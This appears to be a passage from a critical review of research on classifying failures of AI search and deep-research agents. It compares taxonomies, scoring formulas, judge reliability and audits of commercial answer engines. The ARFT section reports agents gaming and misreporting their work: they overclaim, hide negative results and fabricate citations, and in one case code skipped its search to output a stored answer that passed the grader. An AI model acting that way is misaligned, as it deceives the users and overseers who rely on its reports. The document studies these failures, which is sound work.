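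On XBench-DS, the judge found errors in 81% of GPT-5-mini's runs, although 41% of its answers were right, so at least 22 right answers came from runs the judge considered flawed. Most of the errors were premature stopping. The model may have guessed correctly or already known the answers.

Knowing the outcome also can't fully explain the differences between kinds of failure. On BrowseComp-zh, the judge marked 38 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs as premature stopping and only one of MiroThinker's, whose most common error was ineffective queries. This suggests that GPT-5-mini stops searching too soon, while MiroThinker continues with poor queries.

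Hindsight could still distort these labels. Any agent that settles on a wrong answer has, in a sense, stopped too early, and someone who knows the right answer can easily say so. Researchers could check for this by hiding the answer from the judge or having people label some of the runs. The paper gives no figure for agreement with human labels.

### Two research agents with opposite faults

Yu and colleagues also ran two deep-research agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research used GPT-5 and Step-DeepResearch used Step-3.5-Flash. A report could have more than one error:

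| Reports with | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

One agent tends to stop following the user's requirements, while the other meets them by filling gaps with unsupported material. The benchmark's own quality scores for the two, 0.54 and 0.48, show little of this difference. The agents differ in both software and model, so we can't tell from this comparison which is responsible.

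One of the reports with a synthesis hallucination was about whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can measurably benefit its region. The agent cited several economic studies that it had failed to open, and gave precise figures from them, including 18,377 jobs for one airport. It also reported $153 million in direct spending for another airport, although a search snippet had given $295 million, and didn't explain the difference.

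In the finished report, those citations would look like any others, but the log shows that the pages never opened. The judge suspected that the agent made the figures up. The failed page loads don't prove this, because an agent can also pick up a number from a search snippet. Someone would have to search the rest of the log for 18,377 before calling it a fabrication.

In the plant example, claim 2, the outdated workforce figure, is a clear case of contradiction neglect. The retrieved evidence doesn't support claim 3 or claim 4, so both are synthesis hallucinations, even though claim 3 is true. Claim 1's only fault is citing the wrong page, and the list has no category for a true, supported claim with a bad citation.

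### Sorting errors by stage and by cause

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined agents that carry out a whole scientific study. The agents form a hypothesis, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results, write a paper and review it. The 100 tasks come from published papers. For each task, the agent gets a summary of what scientists already knew and what puzzled them, but not the paper's method or findings.

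Eight combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop) attempted every task, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Experts read the logs, code, data and reports without a predefined list of errors, using grounded theory as OPPO did. The resulting taxonomy, ARFT, has 45 failure patterns, each classified in two ways.

The first is the stage where the failure appears: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing or review. Eight patterns, such as goal drift, span several stages. The second is the root cause, of which there are four. The percentages are shares of all 12,712 failures found:

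- Grounding and faithfulness (31.0%): the agent's claims don't match its sources, data, code or logs.
- Cognitive depth and adaptability (27.6%): the agent searches or reasons superficially, or sticks to a plan that isn't working.
- Integrity and alignment (33.5%): it takes shortcuts, overclaims or hides bad results.
- Engineering robustness (7.9%): its code crashes or its files don't work.

Many of the patterns concern experiments, but the following could also occur in an ordinary deep-research report:

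| Pattern | Stage | Root cause | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness: finds a serious flaw in its own work but doesn't fix it | Review | Depth | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming: exaggerates its findings and leaves out negative ones | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% |
| Unremediated adversarial evidence: notes counterevidence but ignores it in the conclusion | Analysis | Integrity | 60.8% |
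| Shallow search: stops searching too early | Retrieval | Depth | 54.9% |
| Methodological and citation fabrication: invents references or procedures while writing | Writing | Grounding | 39.0% |
| Retrieval-to-action gap: finds useful knowledge but doesn't apply it | Retrieval | Grounding | 33.9% |
| Hallucinated evidence: invents references or uses untraceable data | Retrieval | Grounding | 26.4% |
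| Citation decorrelation: cites a source on the right topic that doesn't support the claim | Retrieval | Grounding | 19.0% |

Citation decorrelation is a form of misattribution. In one case, the agent attributed a feature of the Earth's deep interior to mineral composition, but cited research that attributes it to temperature. The source was real and the numbers were right, so only someone who read the source would notice the error.

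The table lists invented references under both retrieval and writing. A reader couldn't tell from the agent's report which category applies, but the log should show whether the reference first appeared in the agent's notes or only in the final text.

The delivered files can reveal more than the log. In one run, the agent was asked to find the best settings for a quantum error-correction scheme. Its program contained a working search, but by default it skipped the search and wrote out a stored answer. The search would run only if someone turned on a setting that the grader left off. The program's comments explained this, but a reader would not have learned it from the answer or a description of the method.

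### How the judge affected the counts

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of discussion and revision. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, labelled all 800 and could open every file and run code to check numbers. On the experts' 50 runs, it agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for root causes. When the same model read only the transcript, its kappas were 0.53 and 0.62.

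Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files. That is probably right for the quantum program, but some of the improvement may come from the extra work done by the judge with the files. It worked over many steps and followed a detailed rubric, while the other judge gave its verdict in a single call. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions, so agreement could be lower on runs they had not discussed.

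The judge's instructions are a bigger concern for the failure counts. They set a target of 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, with a minimum for each stage, such as ten for execution and three for review. An automatic check rejects write-ups with too few, and the next attempt must contain at least five more. The target is lower for runs with a single fatal bug or other limited content. These quotas will tend to make the judge report small or doubtful problems that it might otherwise have left out.

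One rule also requires the judge to record a problem, not give credit, when an agent names a flaw in its own work but doesn't correct it. Fei and colleagues describe this rule as the working definition of uncorrected self-awareness, the most frequent pattern, found in 82.5% of runs. If the rule inflates that figure, comparing the judge with the experts might not reveal it, because the experts used the same rubric.

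The instructions can't fully explain the results, because the judge found hardly any cases of two other review patterns and so wasn't simply filling every category. Some examples of uncorrected self-awareness are also hard to dispute. In a study of forecasting energy use in buildings, the agent wrote in its self-review that its baseline model was almost certainly broken and that its main finding was therefore "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract by reporting a 22.4% improvement over that baseline.

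So the pattern is real and probably common, but the 82.5% estimate of its frequency is shaky. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the patterns under cognitive depth, including this one, because identifying them requires judging the agent's reasoning. They don't report agreement for individual patterns.

### Why a root cause is still an inference

A log records what happened and in what order. To say that one event caused a failure, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it.

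ARFT assigns each failure pattern one fixed root cause instead of investigating each failure separately. Once the judge has chosen "hallucinated evidence", the cause is always grounding. Yet an agent might invent a reference because its search tool crashed, an engineering problem, or because it stopped searching too early, a lack of depth. The root-cause axis helps group patterns, but it adds no evidence about a particular run.

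Fei and colleagues argue that the first three causes all arise because agents lack a "metacognitive loop" in which they check their work against the evidence, act on what they find, and question their approach. They attribute this deficit to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns appear in all eight combinations of model and harness.

Their experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Each of the eight models ran in only one harness. Six shared Claude Code, and the other two each had their own. None of the harnesses seems to have forced an agent to fix the flaws it found. Fei and colleagues point out that a harness could reject a report until the agent corrects the result or the claim. If that worked, the missing check would explain the unfixed flaws as well as a deficit in the model would. They say they didn't test this.

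Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Mr.LHDR* about what failure labels can show. Their benchmark has 102 questions that combine images with web research, and each requires about 12 intermediate conclusions. Across 25 systems, 57% of the required conclusions were missing or wrong. A model labelled each of these failures using the submitted responses, not logs. The most common label, at 34%, was "knowledge override", meaning that the system ignored the evidence in favour of what it had learned in training.

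Guo and colleagues warn that such percentages describe the mix of failures, and are neither failure rates nor evidence of causes. Their own data show why this matters. Knowledge override makes up 19.4% of failures for agents built on an open-source framework and 27.4% for models without a search tool, so the framework agents appear to be less prone to it. But they also failed far more often, on 74% of the required conclusions compared with 48%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all required conclusions lost to knowledge override:

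Framework agents: 0.194 × 0.74 ≈ 14.4%

Models without search: 0.274 × 0.48 ≈ 13.1%

The order is reversed. Knowledge override looked less important for the framework agents only because broken tools caused about 40% of their failures. The same caution applies to DEFT's percentages and ARFT's root-cause shares.

In *Mr.LHDR*, the failure rate rises from 49% for conclusions in the first third of a chain to 69% in the last third. Guo and colleagues say that this pattern doesn't establish propagation, in which early mistakes spoil later steps, because the later conclusions may simply be harder. Early mistakes surely do spoil later steps sometimes, but in one example, a system mistook an iPhone for a Samsung and missed the first seven conclusions, then got the next two right by guessing that a museum was affiliated with the Smithsonian.

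Another limitation is that Wan and colleagues' annotators collected error points only from failed runs. If the 44 or so successful runs contain just as many generic searches and secondary sources, those habits may have little to do with failure. This is a serious possibility, because Yu and colleagues found that most steps on GAIA were faulty but most answers were still right.

Of these studies, DeepVerifier comes closest to a causal test. Its feedback loop gives the agent a diagnosis of its mistake and has it try again. Accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60%. But the feedback may include the right answer if the checker has found it, and a second attempt might succeed without any diagnosis. To measure the effect of the diagnosis itself, researchers would need to compare it with a plain instruction to try again, or with a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

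The same approach would work for the plant agent. Suppose its log shows that it opened page B, which gives the workforce as 640, and then wrote 900. A labeller could reasonably blame carelessness. To test that, someone could restart the run just before the agent wrote the figure and add a note that the two pages disagree. If the agent now wrote 640, it had probably overlooked the conflict. If it still wrote 900, it may have trusted the company over the newspaper, and a reminder to read more carefully wouldn't help.

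## Automatic checking of every claim and action in a run

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split each run into hundreds of small pieces and have a program check every one, instead of relying on what labellers happen to notice in a log. They sort the errors with a taxonomy called PING and test six deep-research agents on their own benchmark, DeepHalluBench.

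### The four categories

Zhan and colleagues treat a run as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarizing. Planning produces actions and summarizing produces claims, with the final report counted as the last summary. They treat the search engine as an outside source, so bad search results are not the agent's fault. PING has four categories:

- Propagation hallucination: an action rests on something the agent hallucinated earlier.
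- Intent hallucination: the agent's plan departs from the user's request, either because an action goes off course or because the plan silently drops a restriction, such as "full-time" in a job search.
- Noise-induced hallucination: the agent retrieves relevant evidence and underuses it.
- Grounding hallucination: the sources don't back a claim. It is a fabrication if nothing in the recorded run supports it, and a misattribution if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does.

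### How the pipeline works

Five of the six agents are commercial products that either charge a lot for automated access or provide no structured log. The pipeline therefore rebuilds each run from the HTML of the product's web page, and the researchers compare the result with the page as displayed. The rebuilt run contains only what the company chooses to show, so if a product reads a source without listing it, any claim taken from that source will look like a fabrication.

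A language model then splits the question into sub-questions, the plans into actions and the summaries into claims. Under its instructions, the model should leave out speculative claims, meaning those with words such as "may", "likely" or "seems". For example, it should leave out "This approach likely improved performance by 15%". An agent can therefore get a better score by hedging made-up claims than by stating them as fact.

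The pipeline next compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites, and each claim in the agent's earlier notes with everything retrieved. It cuts the documents into chunks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim. If a small classifier is more than 99% confident that a chunk entails the claim, the pipeline accepts it. Otherwise, it passes the claim to a language model. A claim counts as supported if at least one document supports it.

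Claims that fail get a second check. If a claim has a citation, the pipeline looks for support in all the retrieved documents, and labels the claim a misattribution if it finds any and a fabrication if it doesn't. Claims in the notes get a different check, because some are reflections on earlier findings that no web page would contain. A language model compares these claims with the ones that have already passed, and can also accept a claim that is common knowledge.

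To check the planning stage, a language model judges whether each action serves the question, given the earlier actions and findings. The pipeline also ranks the sub-questions by relevance to each action and keeps those above a sharp drop in relevance. If no action addresses a sub-question, the agent has neglected it.

### The four scores

Three of the four scores are built from simple shares:

Grounding = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

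Intent = off-course actions / all actions + neglected sub-questions / all sub-questions

Propagation = actions that rest on hallucinated content / all actions

The noise score is more complicated. The pipeline groups similar chunks into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the sub-questions. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its chunks supported a claim. Each ignored cluster c gets a penalty:

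P(c) = S × N / R

S is the number of chunks in the cluster, R is its rank (1 is the most relevant), and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. Ignoring a large, relevant cluster while using less relevant ones therefore costs the most. The score divides the total penalty by an approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the top k clusters and uses all the others:

Noise = total penalty / worst case

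Worst case ≈ number of used clusters × (S₁/1 + S₂/2 + … + Sₖ/k)

Here k is the number of clusters the agent actually ignored, and S₁ is the size of the top-ranked one.

The plant example needs a few more details before we can score it. Suppose the question splits into three sub-questions: when the factory opened, how many people work there, and whether that number is current. The agent takes four actions, and none of them addresses the third sub-question. It also writes the invented 2028 closure in its notes and then searches for job cuts ahead of the closure. The retrieved text forms four clusters:

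| Rank | Cluster | Chunks | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page B on the layoffs and the 640 jobs | 2 | No |
| 2 | Page A on the workforce of 900 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Page B on local reactions | 1 | No |
| 4 | Page A on the company's history | 1 | Yes |

If we count only the four claims in the answer, the scores are:

Grounding = (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

Intent = 0/4 + 1/3 ≈ 0.33

Propagation = 1/4 = 0.25

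Noise = (2 × 2/1 + 1 × 1/3) / (2 × (2/1 + 2/2)) = 4.33 / 6 ≈ 0.72

Claim 1 is a misattribution because it gives the right opening date with the wrong citation. Claims 3 and 4 are fabrications, although claim 3 is true. Claim 2, the outdated figure of 900, passes the grounding check because page A supports it. Only the noise and intent scores indicate a problem with it, and neither identifies the false number.

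Even that sign could disappear if page B were short, because the opening date and the 640 jobs could be in the same chunk. An agent that noted the date from page B would then get credit for using the whole chunk, and the overlooked figure would no longer affect the noise score.

### Results for six systems

Lower scores are better:

| System | Fabrication | Misattribution | Noise | Off-course actions | Neglected sub-questions | Propagation |
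|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.276 | 0.004 | 0.188 | 0.011 |
| OpenAI | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.315 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Perplexity | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.391 | 0.031 | 0.184 | 0.002 |
| Qwen | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.235 | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Grok | 0.151 | 0.126 | 0.481 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.285 | 0.009 |

Gemini, Perplexity, OpenAI and Qwen have almost the same grounding score, between 0.220 and 0.228, but differ more in the types of error they make. About two thirds of OpenAI's grounding errors are fabrications, while more than half of Perplexity's are misattributions. Salesforce's open-source agent has the worst grounding score, 0.320, because about one claim in five cites the wrong source, though it fabricates less than most of the others.

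Salesforce also has the lowest noise score by far. Zhan and colleagues suggest this is because it retrieves less and so has less to overlook. If so, a low noise score doesn't mean an agent is good at picking out important evidence. An agent that found one page and used it would score zero, even if it had missed a lot elsewhere.

Half of the benchmark's 100 questions call for a short answer, and 25 of those have no correct answer. The researchers made these by changing a detail in an answerable question, such as replacing Columbia University with the University of Idaho, and spent about 30 minutes checking each one. The correct response is to report that no answer exists. Salesforce did so for 80% of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini never did so for an unanswerable question.

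Zhan and colleagues conclude that only OpenAI and Perplexity can really tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their percentages don't support this for Perplexity. It reported no answer for 21 of the 50 questions (42%), but only 8 of those were unanswerable, and the other 13 had answers.

### Why the scores don't add up to one number

Zhan and colleagues don't rank the systems by the sum of their four scores, because the scores are "heterogeneous and not directly summable". For example, a grounding score of 0.22 means that 22% of claims failed, but a noise score of 0.22 isn't a percentage of claims, pages or any other countable unit.

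The choice affects the ranking. A simple average of the four scores would make Salesforce look better (0.184, against 0.207 for Perplexity), although Salesforce does better only on noise and Perplexity does better on grounding, intent and propagation.

The researchers don't completely follow their own advice. The intent score adds a share of actions to a share of sub-questions, so it can be as high as 2. They also used the average of all four scores to choose the benchmark's questions, though they call it only a rough guide for that purpose.

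### How far to trust the numbers

The claim checker agreed with human labels for 95.2% of claims from FEVER and 87.3% of those from SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. The FEVER figure is probably too high, because the small classifier's training data included FEVER. Both tests cover only the first check, so they don't measure how well the pipeline separates misattribution from fabrication, or how accurate the noise, intent and propagation scores are.

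Even a good checker can distort small error rates. If it wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, a perfect agent would get a grounding score of up to 0.05 instead of 0. The best four systems differ by only 0.008, which is far too little to rank them.

For the parts without a standard test, two annotators independently labelled 20 runs containing about 8,800 claims, actions and sub-questions. Their agreement with each other (kappa 0.83) shows that people can apply the definitions fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure how well the pipeline agrees with people. The researchers then used the labels to revise the pipeline over three rounds, until it reached the "clean" level of their audit scale. Since they tuned it on these 20 runs, we don't know how well it would match people on new runs.

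The choice of questions is a more basic limitation. Two open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, first attempted a larger pool of questions from three existing benchmarks. The researchers kept the 25 questions from each benchmark on which the two agents had the worst average scores, then added the 25 unanswerable ones. This selection makes sense for a stress test, but the resulting rates don't show how often a product makes errors in ordinary use. It may also have favoured questions that confuse the checker, because the researchers kept questions with many reported errors whether or not those errors were real.

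### Measuring propagation

PING is unusual in measuring propagation. In every system, fewer than 2% of actions rest on earlier hallucinations, yet the paper's abstract names propagation as one of the main reasons agents fail.

One reason for the mismatch is that the propagation score counts only actions, so if an agent invents a figure in its notes and repeats it in the report, the repetition counts as a grounding error. Also, the language model that judges actions receives earlier findings from a memory that, according to the description of the claim check, stores only supported claims. The model would then have no hallucinated claims to trace an action back to. The method may include a further step that supplies them, but as described, it could easily miss cases of propagation.

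Zhan and colleagues measure propagation in a second way for the three systems that show enough of their work. They draw a graph of all the errors in a run and link two errors if one false claim entails a later one, or if an action rests on a false claim. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors at the start of a chain came in the first third of the run, while Salesforce's errors came later.

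These links are weaker evidence of causation than the word "propagation" suggests. A claim can entail a later one because both came from the same misread page, in which case correcting the first might not prevent the second. The paper describes the dependencies as "potential".

The paper's two "cognitive biases" need similar caution. One is that agents use fewer chunks from later searches, even when those searches return more relevant pages. The agents may be fixing on their early findings, or they may already have enough evidence by then. The other is that agents prefer repeated information. In Gemini's runs, used clusters had an average of 4.0 chunks and ignored ones had 2.5. But a cluster counts as used if the agent used any chunk in it, so larger clusters have more chances to count. If an agent picked each chunk at random with a 20% probability, it would use 20% of single-chunk clusters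 and 59% of four-chunk clusters. Comparing clusters of similar relevance, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this effect.

One experiment helps separate the model's effects from those of the software around it, which Fei and colleagues couldn't do. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and kept everything else the same. On 20 questions, the share of propagation in the late part of the run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. They conclude that the pattern comes from the workflow. But this share could stay the same even if GPT-5 made half as many errors.

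### From PIES to PING

PING is Zhan and colleagues' second taxonomy for the same benchmark. Their first, PIES, appeared in the first version of the paper, in January 2026. It sorted hallucinations by whether they occurred in planning or summarizing and by whether they were explicit or implicit. Within months, the researchers had replaced it with PING's four categories.

Most of PING's errors would fit the old grid. A fabricated claim is an explicit summarizing error, and unused evidence is presumably an implicit one. Off-course actions look like explicit planning errors, and neglected restrictions look like implicit ones. PING now combines these two under "intent".

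Propagation changed the most. The first version's abstract already used it to explain why agents fail, but it wasn't one of the two dimensions. In PING it is a type of hallucination, but the paper still uses it to explain hallucinations, which is confusing because a category can't explain the errors it contains.

Zhan and colleagues say PING organizes hallucinations by where the failure lies: in the use of a source, the reading of the question, the use of the retrieved evidence or the run as a whole. They don't explain why they dropped PIES. The new categories are probably easier to act on, since an engineer learns very little from the label "implicit". But they are also less consistent, because the first three describe what is wrong with a step and the fourth where the error came from.

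The conclusion also became more modest. The January abstract reported that "no system achieves robust reliability". The later abstract says that all six systems have reliability gaps on a set of questions that tend to cause hallucination, which is closer to what the test can show.

### Is neglect a hallucination?

Two of PING's categories don't require the agent to say anything false. Suppose a user asks for full-time jobs in Leeds, and the agent lists real jobs there with correct links, but half the jobs are part-time. The user has good reason to complain, but most people wouldn't call the list a hallucination. Under the W, V, P framework of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, it isn't one unless the agent claims that the jobs are full-time. The other category, unused evidence, is similar because a report can leave out a relevant study without making any false or unsupported claim.

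Zhan and colleagues defend their usage mainly by citing earlier work. Hao and colleagues (2025) use "intent hallucination" for omitted or misread instructions, and Ma and colleagues (2024) describe "fact omission", where a model leaves out something its context supports. Zhan and colleagues also argue that unused evidence makes unsupported or incomplete conclusions more likely.

The precedents show that other researchers have stretched the word "hallucination" in the same way, but they don't show that this is a good idea. The second argument gives a reason to measure neglect, but if unused evidence makes hallucination more likely, neglect is more naturally a cause of hallucination than a kind of it. Yu and colleagues call nearly the same errors "observation neglect" and "goal drifting", and reserve "hallucination" for content that the sources don't support.

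These errors are worth measuring. In the plant example, an unused page is the best clue to the one false claim that passed the citation check. But grouping the errors under the name "hallucination" is a problem, because a completely true report can still get a hallucination score above zero.

### Finding the step where an error began

PING counts errors throughout a run, but an engineer may mainly want to know which error made the answer wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find that error. Its benchmark has 693 runs by seven agent frameworks, and 443 of the runs end in a hallucination. The runs average 7.6 steps and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and the use of software tools, so many involve little or no web research.

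A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer is plausible but wrong. The responsible step is the earliest one where correcting it and rerunning the later steps would produce the right answer. In one example, the agent mixes up three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step and passes the mistake to a Python program. The first step is responsible, even though the program produced the wrong number.

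The categories came from a grounded-theory study of 140 runs. There are five, with 14 subcategories between them:

- Planning: the agent introduces false facts or sets the wrong sub-goals.
- Retrieval: it writes a bad query, retrieves incorrect material or misrepresents what it found.
- Reasoning: it makes a mistake in factual, mathematical, scientific or general reasoning.
- Human interaction: the user gives it incorrect information.
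- Tool use: it omits a necessary tool, calls an unnecessary one, gives a tool the wrong arguments or runs conflicting calls at once.

These categories stretch "hallucination" even further than PING does. An arithmetic slip counts, and so does a false statement by the user.

The definition of the responsible step is a causal test that most log studies lack, but the description of the labelling procedure doesn't mention rerunning corrected runs. Annotators judged which step was responsible by reading each run alongside a worked solution and a suggested diagnosis, both written by language models. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases. The suggested diagnoses may account for some of that agreement.

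The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7%. Gemini located reasoning errors most often, at 64.4%, and tool-use errors least often, at 14.6%. The paper's headline figure of 11.6% for tool use is the average of the five proprietary models.

Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its accuracy to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best, but used more than three times as many tokens. The model then stops at the first hallucination it finds, so it doesn't have to trace a wrong answer back through the whole run.

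The scores are low partly because of how Liu, Yang and colleagues chose the runs. They had four models diagnose each run and removed the runs on which all four agreed, which took out the easy cases. The four included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so these two would probably have done better on an unfiltered set. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

For three models tested on runs of different lengths, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. Search agents often take far more than 11 steps. Zhan and colleagues also had a language model identify the error that caused each wrong short answer, and it most often chose a fabrication in the agent's notes. This model has an advantage because it is given a list of the errors already found. But it is also told that the final answer is wrong, and Zhan and colleagues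 don't report how often people would choose the same step.

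## Audits of products that people use

Most people who use a search or deep-research agent see no log, only an answer with some links. Audits of finished products judge that answer by what its readers need. Three large ones cover general answer engines and deep-research agents, legal research tools, and chatbots that answer questions about the news. (An answer engine runs a web search and writes a short cited answer from the results.)

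### From complaints to measures

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one, use answer engines. Seven used YouChat, seven Bing Copilot and seven Perplexity, and all used Google for comparison. In 90-minute sessions, they asked technical questions from their own fields and leading questions on debated topics, such as "Why should zoos exist?", and said what they thought of the results.

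The researchers sorted the comments into 16 complaints. All 21 participants complained about misattribution. One said that a statement was true but that the cited page didn't seem to contain it, which is the fault in claim 1 of the plant answer. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, only one expert in ten noticed invented citation details when working without a checklist. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues encouraged people to click on the links, which may explain the difference. Most users probably don't click on them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

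*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four answer engines and found that, overall, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Answers that seemed more helpful often had more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations, so general impressions of quality are a poor substitute for checking.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turned the complaints into eight measures that a program can compute:

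| Measure | Complaint behind it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Ignores other viewpoints (19 of 21 people) | Answers to debate questions that don't include statements on both sides |
| Overconfident answer | Sounds too certain (16 of 21) | One-sided answers with the top confidence score |
| Relevant statements | Simplistic, padded writing (14 of 21) | Share of statements that help answer the question |
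| Uncited sources | Lists more sources than it uses (13 of 21) | Share of listed sources that the answer never cites |
| Unsupported statements | Missing citations (18 of 21) | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Redundant sources (12 of 21) | Share of listed sources needed to support everything that has support |
| Citation accuracy | Misattribution (21 of 21) | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
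| Citation thoroughness | Distrust of the sources (12 of 20) | Share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes |

The measures don't fully capture some of the participants' complaints. One participant objected to a LinkedIn post as the source for a scientific answer, but citation thoroughness doesn't measure source quality, so an answer that cited only LinkedIn posts could get a perfect score. The measure for missing citations passes a statement that has no citation if any listed page supports it. All 21 participants wanted more detail, but no measure covers that.

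### The two matrices

Five of the measures come from two grids, or matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The factual support matrix records which sources actually support it, according to an LLM judge that reads the full text of each page. If the product lists both pages in the plant example, the matrices look like this, side by side:

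| Claim | Cites A | Cites B | A supports it | B supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in May 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Employs 900 people | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. County's largest plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Will close in 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A citation is accurate if both matrices have a 1 in the same place. Only claim 2's citation to page A qualifies, so:

Citation accuracy = accurate citations / all citations = 1/2

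Citation thoroughness = accurate citations / all supporting pairs = 1/2

Unsupported statements = 2/4

Uncited sources = 1/2

Source necessity = 2/2

With the matrices, an auditor can tell misattribution from missing evidence without a log, as long as the product lists what it read. Claim 1 has its support in the wrong column, while claims 3 and 4 have none in any column. The false claim 2 still passes, as it did with the earlier citation scores, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether answers are right.

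The method the paper describes for computing source necessity could give too high a score. Suppose one page supports three statements, a second page supports one of the three and a third page supports another. The first page alone is enough, so the score should be 1/3. But the method uses the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which finds the largest number of one-to-one pairs between statements and sources. There are three such pairs here, so the score could come out as 3/3.

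### Results by product

The researchers collected answers to 303 questions, 168 on debated topics and 135 from the experts' fields, through the products' public websites. The results describe the products as of August 27, 2025. All figures are percentages:

| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer engines and web search* | | | | | |
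| You.com | 51.6 | 19.4 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 81.6 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| *Deep research* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| YouChat ARI | 0.0 | – | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
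| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

The abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80%, which is roughly right for the deep-research agents. But GPT-5 scored 31.4% with web search and 79.1% in deep-research mode, so a citation score for "ChatGPT" means little without the mode.

A few of the numbers look wrong. Perplexity's deep-research answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations per answer. If 58% of those citations were accurate, three or four per answer pointed to a page that supported the statement. But if 97.5% of statements had no support, the average answer had fewer than one supported statement. Averaging across answers could explain some of this gap, but 97.5% is probably too high.

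GPT-5's deep-research results are suspicious for a different reason. Its scores for relevance, source necessity and thoroughness are all 87.5%, and its share of unsupported statements is 12.5%, which is 100 minus 87.5. These measures have different denominators and would rarely match so closely, so there may be an error in the calculation or the table. The possible error matters because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues present this agent as evidence that near-ideal reliability is possible.

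The support judge is another weak point. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, which the researchers call moderate. They report about 80,000 support checks across all agents. But GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged 142 statements and 18 sources, so checking every statement against every source for that agent alone would have taken nearly 800,000 checks. Either the researchers checked only some of the pairs or the 80,000 figure is out of date. They also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the sources, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so some statements may count as unsupported only because the judge couldn't read the page.

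### Is a one-sided answer an error?

A list of true, well-cited reasons to ban bottled water answers the question "Why should we ban bottled water?" and would contain no errors under most of the taxonomies in the earlier sections.

The participants objected mainly because the sources often covered both sides and the answer didn't. One-sidedness is therefore a form of omission, because the agent had relevant evidence and left it out. It is also hard to notice from a single answer. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep-research agent why we should *not* ban bottled water, it reported that the number of plastic bottles in one university's waste rose by 8.5% after a ban. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs to know about that increase, however they phrase the question.

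One-sidedness is a fault when the user wants to make up their mind, but not when the user is preparing one side of a debate. DeepTRACE's measure can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't compare the answer with its sources, and an answer passes if it contains a single opposing sentence. That is very little to require of a report of 142 statements, yet more than half of GPT-5's deep-research answers to debate questions failed. A better measure would count the opposing arguments that appear in the sources but not in the answer.

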